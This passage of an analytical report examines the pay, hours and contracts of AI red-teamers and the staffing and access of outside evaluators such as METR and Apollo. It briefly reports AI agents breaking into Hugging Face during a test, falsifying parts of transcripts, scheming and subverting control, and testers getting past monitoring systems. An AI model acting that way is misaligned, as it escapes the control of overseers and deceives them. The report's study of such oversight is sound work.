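People who do paid data work often can't use their free hours for testing. Two-thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. The median respondent worked 29 paid hours a week at $15 an hour. Someone with those hours and that pay who also waits eight unpaid hours a week averages $11.76 an hour across all 37 hours.

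Only 22 survey respondents said they had ever worked out their hourly pay including time spent waiting, and about 16 of them believed they had earned less than the minimum wage for some period. People who suspect they are underpaid are probably more likely to do this calculation, so these answers are weak evidence about the other respondents' pay.

More than half of the respondents (53%) also weren't paid for the tests they had to pass to qualify for work, and a worker can pass one and then get no tasks. Nearly a third had been suspended at some point, usually without pay. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, one worker said, good jobs sometimes appeared in the middle of the night, so people left their computers on and started work at 3 a.m. A parent who was free only for three hours in the afternoon would have missed those jobs.

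The example closest to red-teaming comes from a former worker on the platform Outlier, who did what the platform called adversarial probing. The worker had up to two hours per task to make the model fail, and was paid nothing if it didn't.

Testers who are paid only when they succeed earn less as models become more robust. Suppose a two-hour task pays $40 if the tester succeeds and nothing otherwise. A tester who succeeds half the time earns an average of $10 an hour. If the developer makes the model more robust and the same tester succeeds only one time in five, the average falls to $4. Testers who need the income would have to leave just as weaknesses became harder to find, and the developer might mistake their departure for a lack of skilled testers.

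Companies also tend to test in bursts. The Chinese interviewees often tested a product after it was finished and shortly before its release. A practitioner in the American study said her team did red-teaming only for major releases, because of the cost and the delay. People who are free only at other times can't help these teams much.

### Insecure contracts and hidden labour

Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that outsourcing makes testers harder to see and protect. They work at Microsoft Research and base their argument on earlier research, with no new data. In their account, red teams are expensive, so smaller developers may buy testing from specialist firms, while larger ones increasingly shift it to data-work companies, often overseas. Temporary workers in many countries then each do small pieces of the work. This makes it hard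 for outsiders to find out who did the work and on what terms, and hard for the workers to claim the protection that employees have.

Gillespie and colleagues expect this because much the same happened with content moderation. Social media companies also had contract workers make unpleasant judgements, and the public was slow to learn what those workers were going through.

The American survey provides some evidence for the argument. Its respondents worked for 28 vendors. One of these, GlobalLogic, employs some people directly and gets others through at least seven smaller firms. A worker at one of those firms, assigned to Google projects, had no holiday pay or sick leave and pointed out that GlobalLogic's direct employees got benefits the worker didn't. To get better conditions, this worker would have to persuade a subcontractor that depends on GlobalLogic, which depends on Google.

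But independent contractors in the survey earned nearly as much an hour as full-time employees. Their median wage was $20.50, compared with $21 for full-time employees and $14.60 for part-time employees. However, 56% of contractors weren't paid for training, compared with 10% of full-time employees, and American contractors have no legal right to a minimum wage or overtime. The survey's figures for contractors are based on only about 30 people.

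It is less clear how much these conditions drive people away. Respondents had been with their current employer for a median of one year, and 21% had stayed longer than three. High turnover would produce these figures, but so would rapid hiring as the industry grew after 2022, and a survey of people who are mostly still in the job can't distinguish between the two.

The interviews give a better idea of why someone might leave. Workers described unexplained suspensions, promotions that added more work than pay, and no obvious next job. Several wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved, because they could work from home at hours that suited them. One complained that non-disclosure agreements kept people from describing their work on a résumé. A tester with skills that another employer wants may therefore have no good way to prove them.

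Better-paid specialists have an easier time, but many of them have another income. An academic who had tested models for several companies told Singh and colleagues that she learned something from each one and got better at testing. She acknowledged that she didn't depend on the money, and that temporary work without benefits was different for people who did. Gillespie and colleagues add that some outside experts receive prestige, job opportunities or free use of the model as compensation. A salaried professor may accept that, but an equally knowledgeable midwife paid by the shift may not be able to.

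Contracts can also keep testers from reporting problems they have already found. Contracted red-teamers often decided not to tell a company about a safety problem because they might want to discuss it publicly later and didn't want to break their non-disclosure agreement. More time or higher pay wouldn't fix this, but different contract terms might.

Some managers don't want the testers to succeed. One of the Chinese interviewees said his managers "want the blue team to win," meaning the defenders. His team had gotten a model to invent news of weather disasters. The managers first thought the material might attract visitors to the product through social media, but later they were furious and ordered the team to stop. A second team under the same managers would probably have added nothing.

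### The strain of playing the attacker

Red-teamers see unpleasant material similar to what content moderators see, but they also have to provoke it. To find out whether a chatbot would help a child trafficker, for example, a tester may have to imagine being one, invent a plan, ask for help with it and read the reply. Gillespie and colleagues warn that this can cause "moral injury", distress that comes from acting against one's own moral code.

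Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, also attribute particular harms to this back-and-forth with the model and argue that red-teamers' unmet mental-health needs are a workplace safety issue. They look at how actors, mental-health professionals, conflict photographers and content moderators cope with comparable demands, and propose ways for individuals and organisations to adapt those practices. An actor who plays a murderer, for instance, has to step out of the role after each performance. The comparison seems sensible, but these are proposals, and there is little direct research on how red-teaming affects people.

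In the American survey, 62% of respondents said their employer offered no mental-health support. Only 1% had a limit on the time they spent on sensitive content. Most could in theory refuse such content or move to another project, but one worker said there might then be no tasks at all, so protecting their health could mean losing income.

Safeguards would reduce the hours each tester can give. If an organiser allowed two hours of disturbing work a day, a full-time tester would do ten hours of it a week and spend the other 30 on other work, such as writing up findings or building tests. Getting 40 hours of this testing a week would take four full-time testers, or 20 people working two hours each. Part-timers may therefore be nearly as useful as full-time staff for this type of testing, provided they don't need long to learn the job, but using them would expose more people to the material.

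One respondent, a technical writer, thought that nobody should do sensitive work for more than six months to a year, after which the employer should find them another role at the same pay. That would protect people, but it would also move testers to other work just when they had become good at testing.

Volunteers get whatever protection the organisers choose to provide. The organisers of the DEF CON exercise had therapists on call. When nobody used them, the organisers took that as a sign that the event had been safe. Gillespie and colleagues reply that people may need help and not ask for it.

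The burden may also fall unevenly. *Organization Matters* concludes that companies disproportionately assign this work to people from marginalised groups, especially when it involves harmful content. One of the two women among the 17 interviewees said she felt slightly uncomfortable when a male colleague presented pornographic material to the team, but not when a woman did. With so few women interviewed, the study can show that such problems exist but not how common they are.

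### Testers who know a language, a place or a disability

Skill is least likely to limit who can test a model when the harm depends on a language, a disability or a community, because many people have the necessary knowledge from ordinary life. A student at DEF CON asked a model about her home town in India, which she said wasn't even on Google, and got only a general answer. At an event in Tulsa, a model couldn't answer a participant's questions about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black community in Georgia that now lies under a reservoir. Professional testers probably wouldn't have thought to ask about either place.

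These two failures were fairly harmless, and a developer could have guessed that its model knew little about very small places. The argument is stronger for insults and stereotypes. A security specialist told Singh and colleagues that he was a white, middle-class, middle-aged man and really hard to offend, so he didn't know how to judge what would hurt other people. Asking other people would solve that problem in a way that more security training wouldn't.

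Another reason to have many evaluators is that people often disagree about whether an answer is unfair or offensive. They can usually agree whether a model has leaked a password, so a single expert can confirm the leak. But to learn how a community would react to a joke about it, a developer has to find and pay quite a few of its members.

In that case, who takes part depends on time, pay and invitations. Singh and colleagues list registration fees, physical and online accessibility, and lack of awareness among the barriers to public exercises. A Black student who attended the DEF CON event said that many people in their community hadn't heard of it. In the data workers' survey, 34% of respondents said they had a disability, and some people in this line of work can't manage a conventional job because of their health. They can test from home in short sessions, but many couldn't attend a crowded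 live event. Only three of 42 respondents had a workplace accommodation for their disability.

Paying marginalised people to take part also answers the objection that inviting them can be exploitative. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking them to explain their own marginalisation can easily become so. Another student at DEF CON worried that companies were using such events to collect participants' data while appearing to listen to communities.

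Some practitioners counter that people can know a community well without knowing how to test a model. A participant at the Tulsa event agreed, saying that most people in the room were close to complete beginners and that the event gave them too much at once: "It's kind of hard to give caviar to a baby." The participant wanted organisers to start with simple material and build up.

Some failures are also invisible in a single conversation. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues mention research by Hofmann and others, who found that language models linked African-American English with more negative stereotypes, lower-status jobs and harsher criminal judgements than standard American English. A speaker of the dialect who gets a cautious answer about a job can't tell whether the same question in standard American English would have got a better one. Someone has to put the same request in both dialects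 many times and compare the results. This takes both a speaker who knows which phrases are natural and a researcher who knows how to set up the comparison.

The studies contain little evidence on how much help lay testers need. One Chinese interviewee said his company trains users as attackers and places them among its professional red-teamers, but he gave no results. *Organization Matters* cites a finding by Dominique and colleagues that ready-made prompt templates helped outside testers without red-teaming expertise perform better. None of the four studies compares trained and untrained members of the same community, or counts what either group finds when working with a skilled partner.

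Still, it seems an organiser can supply this kind of skill fairly quickly. If a Hausa speaker can report a useful failure with just a template and a partner, the main limits are the organiser's money and willingness to invite people.

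## Hiring, salary and training records

If a lack of money limited an evaluator, it should soon hire more staff after a large grant, not just raise salaries and leave posts unfilled. Donors have given METR much more money since 2024, and METR publishes its salary ranges, so its records allow a rough test.

### METR's money

In 2024 the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund large charitable projects, raised about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research institute RAND on tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of this was for work at METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

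A year later METR was seeking more money. It told donors in its progress report for September to November 2025 that three workstreams could each make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. METR wanted to assess the risk of losing control of AI across the whole industry, measure what AI agents can do, and find out how well software can monitor them.

In an undated appeal for donations, METR's founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the main constraint on its research was growing the team. She added that fundraising limited recruitment to some degree, because pay at AI companies was rising so fast. METR wants people who might otherwise work for AI developers because it has to judge the developers' arguments that their models are safe, and those arguments increasingly depend on details of how the developers trained the models.

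Business Insider visited METR's Berkeley office in July 2026. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the resulting article, Barnes wanted a team many times larger and said METR could now raise the money for it but couldn't find the people. METR had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Business Standard reports that METR has since secured commitments of about $71 million over six months.

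The six months must be when donors committed the $71 million, because spending that much in six months would come to about $2 million per employee. That period may have begun before the interview, in which case Barnes probably already knew about some of the money.

At an assumed loaded cost of $600,000 a person-year, these sums would pay for the following amounts of work:

| When | Amount | Person-years |
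|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $17 million raised | 28 |
| November 2025 | about $15 million sought for 2026 | 25 |
| By September 2026 | about $71 million committed | 118 |

The 118 person-years would keep 35 people employed for a little over three years, not counting computing costs. METR's computing costs are lower than most evaluators' would be, because AI companies let it use their models for free.

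So METR can afford its present staff and some growth, but $71 million isn't enough for a team many times larger. If METR tripled to 105 people, it would spend $63 million a year and use up the commitments in under 14 months. But if donors kept committing $71 million every six months, METR could pay about 237 people. Whether Barnes is right that money is no longer the limit depends on how long donors stay this generous and how large she wants METR to be.

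METR has also become stricter about whose money it takes. In Barnes's appeal, it was still open to donations from AI companies' employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. To protect its independence, METR now refuses all donations from employees of leading AI companies. An organisation desperate for money would find such a rule hard to keep.

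### What the vacancies show

*Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a listing on the job site Jobera, gives the salary for a METR research post as $285,548 to $503,116. METR posted the vacancy on 10 March, and it was still open on 12 June. The top salary matches the figure Business Insider reported in the summer, so METR apparently didn't raise its maximum over those months.

The unchanged pay range is some evidence against a severe shortage, because in Arrow's model employers with unfilled posts keep raising their pay. But METR may have raised the range before March, or it may be offering recruits more within the same range, and the advertisement wouldn't show either change. A three-month-old vacancy also doesn't prove that METR couldn't fill it, because research organisations often leave one advertisement up and hire several people through it.

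METR's staff also grew, from 30 people in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, to about 35 in July. At five more people a quarter, METR would need three and a half years to triple in size. This is healthy growth for a small nonprofit but slower than Barnes wants.

The pool of recruits depends on the post. In March, METR advertised for an engineer to run the cloud computing systems on which it tests models. METR (2026) offers $285,548 to $428,581 and requires at least eight years of experience with cloud infrastructure, while knowledge of AI safety is welcome but optional. Thousands of ordinary technology companies employ such engineers, so METR should be able to attract one if it pays enough. The research post has the same minimum salary but a maximum about $75,000 higher, which suggests that METR expects to pay more for the best researchers.

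Barnow and colleagues advised looking at what employers do when they can't hire. METR can probably sponsor visas outside the usual American lottery, which lets it search abroad. It encourages people to apply even if their background isn't a perfect fit. In the spring of 2026 it also hired researchers from leading PhD programmes and gave full-time jobs to some of its strongest infrastructure contractors. These are roughly the adjustments one would expect from an employer with a real shortage. But METR still requires its infrastructure engineer to work on site in Berkeley and have eight years of experience.

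Demand for METR's work was also rising quickly. Governments, companies and even religious groups had asked it for help, and OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face attack. This fits Arrow and Capron's "dynamic shortage", in which demand keeps growing faster than employers and workers can react. Barnes also thinks a rational society would put a larger share of its AI investment into safety and evaluation. She may well be right, but that is a claim about how many evaluators there should be, which job vacancies can't confirm.

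### Many applicants and few recruits

METR attributed its hiring that spring to "strong interest from candidates" and generous donors. A few weeks later, Barnes complained of a shortage of talent. Both can be true if many people apply but few can do the work.

Finding the few applicants who can do the job takes time. Suppose that 1,000 people apply and 20 of them could do it. A work test that passes 90% of the able applicants and wrongly passes 5% of the others would let through 18 able people and 49 others, so only 27% of those who pass could do the job. A second test, equally accurate and with errors unrelated to the first's, would leave about 16 able people and two or three others.

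If a METR researcher spent an hour marking each test, the two rounds would take 1,067 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. The people best able to mark the tests are also the people who evaluate AI models, so each round of hiring takes them away from evaluation. An organisation with plenty of money and applicants can therefore still grow slowly. Larger salaries might make this worse by attracting more unsuitable applicants.

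When people send METR a general expression of interest, it typically gives the promising candidates one to three work tests and one or two interviews. The first test should take less than 45 minutes for some roles but may take up to three hours for others. METR pays for any test that should take more than an hour. Ideally, candidates then work for a trial period of one to four weeks.

The trial is the main burden on candidates. A doctoral student or a contractor who already works for METR can probably find four weeks easily. An engineer with a job and a mortgage may have to use a year's holiday or resign without knowing whether METR will keep them. METR says it is open to working out the arrangements with each candidate, but the process still favours people whose time is flexible. Free time may therefore affect who becomes a full-time evaluator, even though the job pays very well.

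Managers may also be scarce. METR's recent recruits include an experienced chief operating officer and a nonprofit founder. An organisation of 35 people can get by with informal management, but one of 105 needs formal management, which a brilliant researcher won't necessarily be good at.

### Why a high salary may still be too low

METR's president, Chris Painter, pointed to equity and regulation rather than a simple lack of talent. He said METR's pay is close to the companies' but doesn't include equity (shares in the employer). He thought more of the companies' staff might join if there were a clear system of regulation, and that the field could grow very quickly once industry agreed on common rules or governments set them.

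If Painter is right, many of the people METR needs already exist but prefer their present jobs, so more training would help less than a better offer. There may be quite a few of them. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI's development might already have outpaced human control. If one in a hundred of them joined METR, it would gain 13 people, more than a third of its present staff, though giving up shares is a much bigger sacrifice than signing a letter.

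Matching the missing shares in cash would be expensive. Suppose that METR pays 35 people $400,000 each and finds a 36th who will come only for $500,000. If it has to raise everyone else's salary to the same level to keep them content, the new person costs $500,000 plus 35 raises of $100,000, or $4 million a year. METR could easily afford another $400,000 salary and still decide that this candidate isn't worth $4 million a year. Barnes would then see a lack of people, even though enough money would solve the problem.

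Not everyone at METR thinks enough qualified people exist. Neev Parikh, a researcher there, said the shortage already limited how many questions the team could study, particularly about how models reason internally, and that he would be very happy if the field had ten times as many people. Few people have worked on that subject for long, so higher pay would mostly move them between employers until others learned it.

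### Companies and public institutes

OpenAI has advertised a post on its Preparedness team, which deals with severe risks from its models, at $295,000 to $445,000. METR's range for researchers is about $286,000 to $503,000. METR's salaries are therefore competitive with those of at least one developer it evaluates, and the remaining gap in pay is mostly in shares.

Governments are less able to compete on pay. In 2023, the British taskforce that became UK AISI acknowledged that it couldn't match AI companies' compensation. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI systems, and the EU AI Office also have to recruit within public pay rules. Like the unfilled teaching posts that Veneri described, a vacancy at one of these bodies is therefore poor evidence that skilled people are scarce.

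The British government built a large team despite the taskforce's admission. UK AISI can offer things that few other employers can, including access to unreleased models and some influence on policy, and evidently enough people accept lower pay in return. It is less clear whether they stay, since experience at UK AISI probably makes them more attractive to the companies.

Unlike in 2023, governments can now get some of this work from outside organisations that pay close to company salaries. UK AISI helps fund METR, and the EU AI Office pays METR for technical assistance on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Contracts let European officials use a nonprofit that pays $500,000 salaries, which they could never approve themselves. METR calls the European contract a small part of its income, so this work still only supplements that of the office's own staff.

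However, if METR can't hire more evaluators, more money from government contracts will mostly change which questions its existing staff work on. Sharing software may help more. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations on a large scale, and says the intended users include at least one government unit. An institute that adopts Hawk may need fewer of the expensive infrastructure engineers METR has been advertising for, though it will still need someone to maintain the platform.

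### What rejected trainees show

Training programmes could eventually increase the supply of evaluators and red-teamers, but they require very different amounts of time. MATS pays participants a stipend and pairs them with experienced researchers for about three months of full-time research. SPAR arranges part-time research projects with mentors, which people can do remotely alongside a degree or a job. ARENA teaches the engineering skills that AI safety research requires, including how to build evaluations, in an intensive course of several weeks.

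Someone who works 40 hours a week for 12 weeks puts in 480 hours. Someone with ten free hours a week needs 48 weeks to put in the same time, and would probably forget more between sessions. A 16-hour weekend hackathon is enough to try the work and meet people who do it, but hardly enough to learn it. Stipends matter for the longer programmes because even talented people can't attend an unpaid one if they can't go three months without income.

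Short events can still provide evaluators with test subjects. METR helped run a "man vs machine" hackathon in 2025 to find out how much AI speeds up new software projects. More than 100 coders took part and produced one output each. They needed ordinary programming skill and a little time, but no knowledge of evaluation.

A high rejection rate does not by itself show that there is a large pool of unused talent. A programme may turn away nine applicants in ten because they lack the necessary skills, because it has too few mentors, or because there are few jobs afterwards.

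Applicant counts and rejection rates can mislead when people apply to more than one programme. If the same 1,000 people apply to three programmes with 100 places each, every programme rejects 90% of its applicants, and adding up the programmes' figures gives 3,000 applicants. But if nobody takes two places, 300 of the 1,000 people get in somewhere, so only 70% miss out altogether.

A programme could learn more from its mentors' shortlists. If mentors fill every place and list other applicants they would have taken, the programme is short of mentors or stipend money. If they leave places empty, they found too few good applicants. Mentors are often working researchers, so it is hard to add more without taking time from research.

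Trainees' later jobs show whether there are posts for them, but not every graduate who gets a job does so because of the programme. The fairest comparison is between applicants who were only just accepted and those who were only just rejected, because the two groups should be about equally able. If 30 of 50 accepted applicants work in AI testing two years later, and so do 25 of 50 rejected ones, the programme seems to have added about five testers, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. If only five of the rejected applicants do, the training or the contacts it provided probably made a large difference.

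It would also be a bad sign if many well-rated graduates looked for evaluation jobs and didn't find them, because the field would then be short of posts, or of posts suited to beginners. A new graduate doesn't qualify for a METR engineering post that requires eight years of experience, and doubling a training programme's intake wouldn't help METR fill that post sooner.

METR recruits doctoral students, so universities have usually paid for several years of their training before METR chooses whom to hire. Becker's theory predicts this for portable skills. The arrangement works well for METR as long as universities keep producing suitable people and the companies don't hire them first.

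### Whether METR adds evaluators or moves them

METR's growth does not enlarge the field if its recruits would otherwise have done similar work elsewhere. Barnes disputes that METR has drawn people away from other safety work. She says she tracks this when hiring, and that only about two or three of METR's staff had full-time jobs in technical AI safety before they joined.

A critic replied that about half the names on METR's staff list had been around AI safety for years, and named 14 of them. Some had done research as students, while others had given out grants or worked in policy or operations. The critic thought they would probably be working on a related project if METR didn't exist.

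Barnes and the critic mostly disagreed about whom to count. Barnes found that most of the 14 had never held a full-time post in technical safety research. The critic thought this test was too narrow, because people who can manage, communicate or start organisations may be more valuable to the field than another technical researcher. On either count, METR accounts for a small part of the movement of staff. Barnes listed 30 people at Anthropic who she believed had already worked on safety elsewhere for several years, and the critic accepted that Anthropic and OpenAI had taken on more talent than METR.

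Neither count shows what would have happened without METR. Barnes pointed out that some recruits couldn't easily have taken other jobs, for reasons such as their health or where they lived. Hiring such a person adds to the field even if they have spent years in it, while hiring someone who turned down UK AISI to join METR adds little or nothing.

It also matters whether anyone fills the job that a recruit leaves. Suppose that whenever a post in AI safety falls vacant, there is a chance *a* that someone from outside the field takes it, a chance *b* that someone inside the field does, and a chance *c* that it stays empty. If someone inside takes it, their old post falls vacant and the same thing happens again. The chance P that a new post eventually brings one more person into the field is therefore

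P = a + bP, so P = a / (a + c)

If outsiders take 30% of vacant posts, insiders take 50% and 20% stay empty, P is 60%. The insiders' share drops out of the formula, so METR can recruit heavily from other safety organisations without shrinking the field, as long as those organisations eventually hire replacements from outside. However, the formula doesn't account for experience, and a newcomer may take years to become as useful as the person they replace.

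Hiring can add to the number of people who investigate AI companies from outside, or just move them between organizations. In the autumn of 2025, METR hired Tom Cunningham, a senior economist who had most recently been a data scientist at OpenAI. His economics is useful for studying how AI affects productivity, and hiring him probably didn't take anyone away from other evaluators. METR's technical staff now also includes Ryan Greenblatt, who is best known for his work at Redwood Research. Redwood also investigates AI companies from outside, so his move leaves the number of outside investigators unchanged unless Redwood replaces him.

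In September 2026, researchers also left Anthropic and Google DeepMind for METR. These moves let more people check the companies from outside, but somewhat weaken safety work inside them. Both companies can offer shares as well as a salary, so they will probably find it easier to replace the researchers than a small nonprofit would.

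## Full-time outside teams in 2026: how they are staffed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI then let three outside researchers study what the agents had done and why. The researchers published enough about their time, data and terms to show fairly clearly what such a study takes.

### Six days at OpenAI

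Two of the three, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked for METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, was a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clarify how it had put the data together and to run more experiments, and again on 15 and 16 August to give them a fuller set of records. They published on 26 August, four weeks after they first arrived.

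They had about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours. Spending all of that on the transcripts would have allowed under seven minutes for each, and the transcripts were extremely long. Ten seconds on each message or file would have taken another 194 hours.

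The researchers therefore had AI agents do much of the reading. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 in free credits from the company to run AI models, or roughly $22,000 per researcher per day on site. OpenAI also let the researchers run models much faster than customers normally can. Three equally able volunteers with ordinary accounts couldn't have finished reviewing the material in time.

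Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's later complaint that the AI agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The people misread things too. Until their third visit, they thought "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, meant a phase of some project, when it was actually an agent's name. If OpenAI had invited them only once, they might well have published the mistake. They also couldn't assume the transcripts were accurate, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

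OpenAI decided which dates the team could study, and kept its own investigation and planned fixes out of scope. It could also redact non-public information, and it limited the team to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the team's private report to OpenAI. The researchers say that, except where their report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. They also admit that they worried their report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. Higher pay wouldn't remove that worry, because investigators without legal powers need developers to invite them.

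### Six METR researchers at Anthropic

In October, Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team nearly the same access as an employee. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic therefore shows the evidence to outsiders, who publish their conclusions.

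METR's team at Anthropic has six people. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

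Anthropic has three levels of outside assessment:

- At the first, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- At the second, evaluators get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can dispute them in public.
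- At the third, evaluators have similar publication rights and employee-like access. METR is the only one so far.

A part-time specialist could probably do some of the first kind of work. A virologist with a university job could review one chapter over a few weeks if Anthropic let her see the evidence behind it. She would struggle with the third kind, which involves learning how a whole company trains and monitors its models.

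Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise, independence, enough access and the freedom to publish. Expertise includes being able to recognise a misleading result, for example from a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims. Independence includes owning no shares in the company being evaluated. The share requirement makes recruitment harder, because many of the people who know these systems best have worked for a developer that paid them partly in shares.

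EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Evaluators also need someone who can negotiate. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, and that Anthropic became more flexible only as the talks went on. A volunteer working alone would find it hard to bargain with a company's lawyers for months.

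### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced a first round of embedded work in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations involved have quite different jobs.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will look for "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors under control. They want to know whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

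METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, but haven't settled its scope.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce takes no payment, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, while OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. The two plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027.

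Goodfire studies how models process information internally. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Zvi Mowshowitz writes on his blog, thezvi, that this looks a lot like contract work, and he seems to be right. Goodfire adds skilled people to OpenAI's safety effort, which may be very useful, but it does much less to check OpenAI from outside.

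The terms for METR at Anthropic differ considerably from those for Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with staff | Much as with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has authorised | Researchers whom OpenAI makes available |
| Unreleased models | Part of the team's work | Selected models and saved copies | At least one, but no published results about it |
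| Limits on publication | Redactions in narrow categories | Redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions of non-public information |

### What a full-time team can do

These assignments vary widely in size. METR also lists two exercises, each three weeks long, in which outsiders tried to get past the systems that developers use to monitor their own agents. One METR employee did this at Anthropic, and a METR employee and a Redwood employee did it at OpenAI. The testers found new weaknesses in both exercises.

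| Assignment | People | Time | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring at Anthropic (published in March) | 1 | three weeks | 15 |
| Hugging Face investigation (August) | 3 | six days on site | 18 |
| Monitoring at OpenAI (October) | 2 | three weeks | 30 |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | 6 | four months | about 520 |

The person-day figures assume five-day weeks. An engineer with another job could in principle make time for one of the three-week exercises, but four months would require a long leave of absence or a new job.

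Apollo's 520 person-days are about 4,160 hours. Twenty-four volunteers with ten free hours a week could work that many hours in four months, but OpenAI would have to vet and supervise 24 people instead of six. If each person needed 40 hours to learn the company's internal systems, Apollo's team would spend 240 hours on this and the volunteers 960, almost a quarter of their total. The volunteers would also need to be free during office hours, because OpenAI's protocols call for a secure environment on site.

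A team that stays for months can study how a model changes during training by comparing checkpoints, the copies of the model that developers save along the way. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will be able to question intermediate checkpoints and see results from the training tasks, including rewards and any available reasoning. Suppose a finished model hides its mistakes in 5% of tests. If an early checkpoint did so in 1%, something in training probably made the habit worse. If it did so in 20%, training reduced the habit but didn't remove it. A tester who sees only the finished model can't tell these cases apart, and OpenAI would need to respond differently to each.

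Ordinary testing before release gives outsiders much less to work with. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final model, a version without guardrails, the raw chain of thought, a set-up guide and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR used the models through OpenAI's API, so a qualified part-timer with permission could have done some of the testing from home. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the results.

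Full-time staff can also carry what they learn from one model to the next. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or sections of them. Someone who has read the earlier reports is more likely to notice that a problem remains unfixed or that the company has dropped a promised safeguard. Apollo Research likewise needed results from older models to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol posed a higher risk. Its *Scheming research* describes how it compared Sol with recent OpenAI models and with checkpoints from before Sol's release. Apollo found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer.

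A volunteer could build up the same knowledge by returning every few months, if the developer kept inviting them and they were free each time. An evaluator with several employees depends less on one person's schedule. METR published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day Anthropic released the model.

Much of the newer work doesn't follow release dates, so outside teams have more to do between releases and can more easily employ people permanently. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company rather than one product and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically.

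### Where access is the limit

Even UK AISI, with its large team, couldn't confirm that the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 worked. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with them and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed the fix. The institute couldn't properly test the version OpenAI released, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word (Transformer, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, 2026). A lack of skill or money probably wasn't the reason.

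METR's work in the autumn of 2026 allows a better comparison, because the same organisation, with the same staff pool and pay scales, had agreements with two developers. At Anthropic it can assess risks, incidents and practices across the company. At OpenAI its first assessment covers one training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than METR had proposed. METR might find a neglected safety procedure at Anthropic but miss the same fault at OpenAI because it fell outside the agreed run. Better-trained or better-paid researchers would have the same problem. The comparison isn't perfect, since METR may also have had fewer people to spare for OpenAI, but staffing doesn't explain restrictions that OpenAI wrote into its agreements with other evaluators too.

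In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Critics say the November terms fall well short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors can't read employees' Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This requirement may deter engineers who want to describe a problem in confidence.

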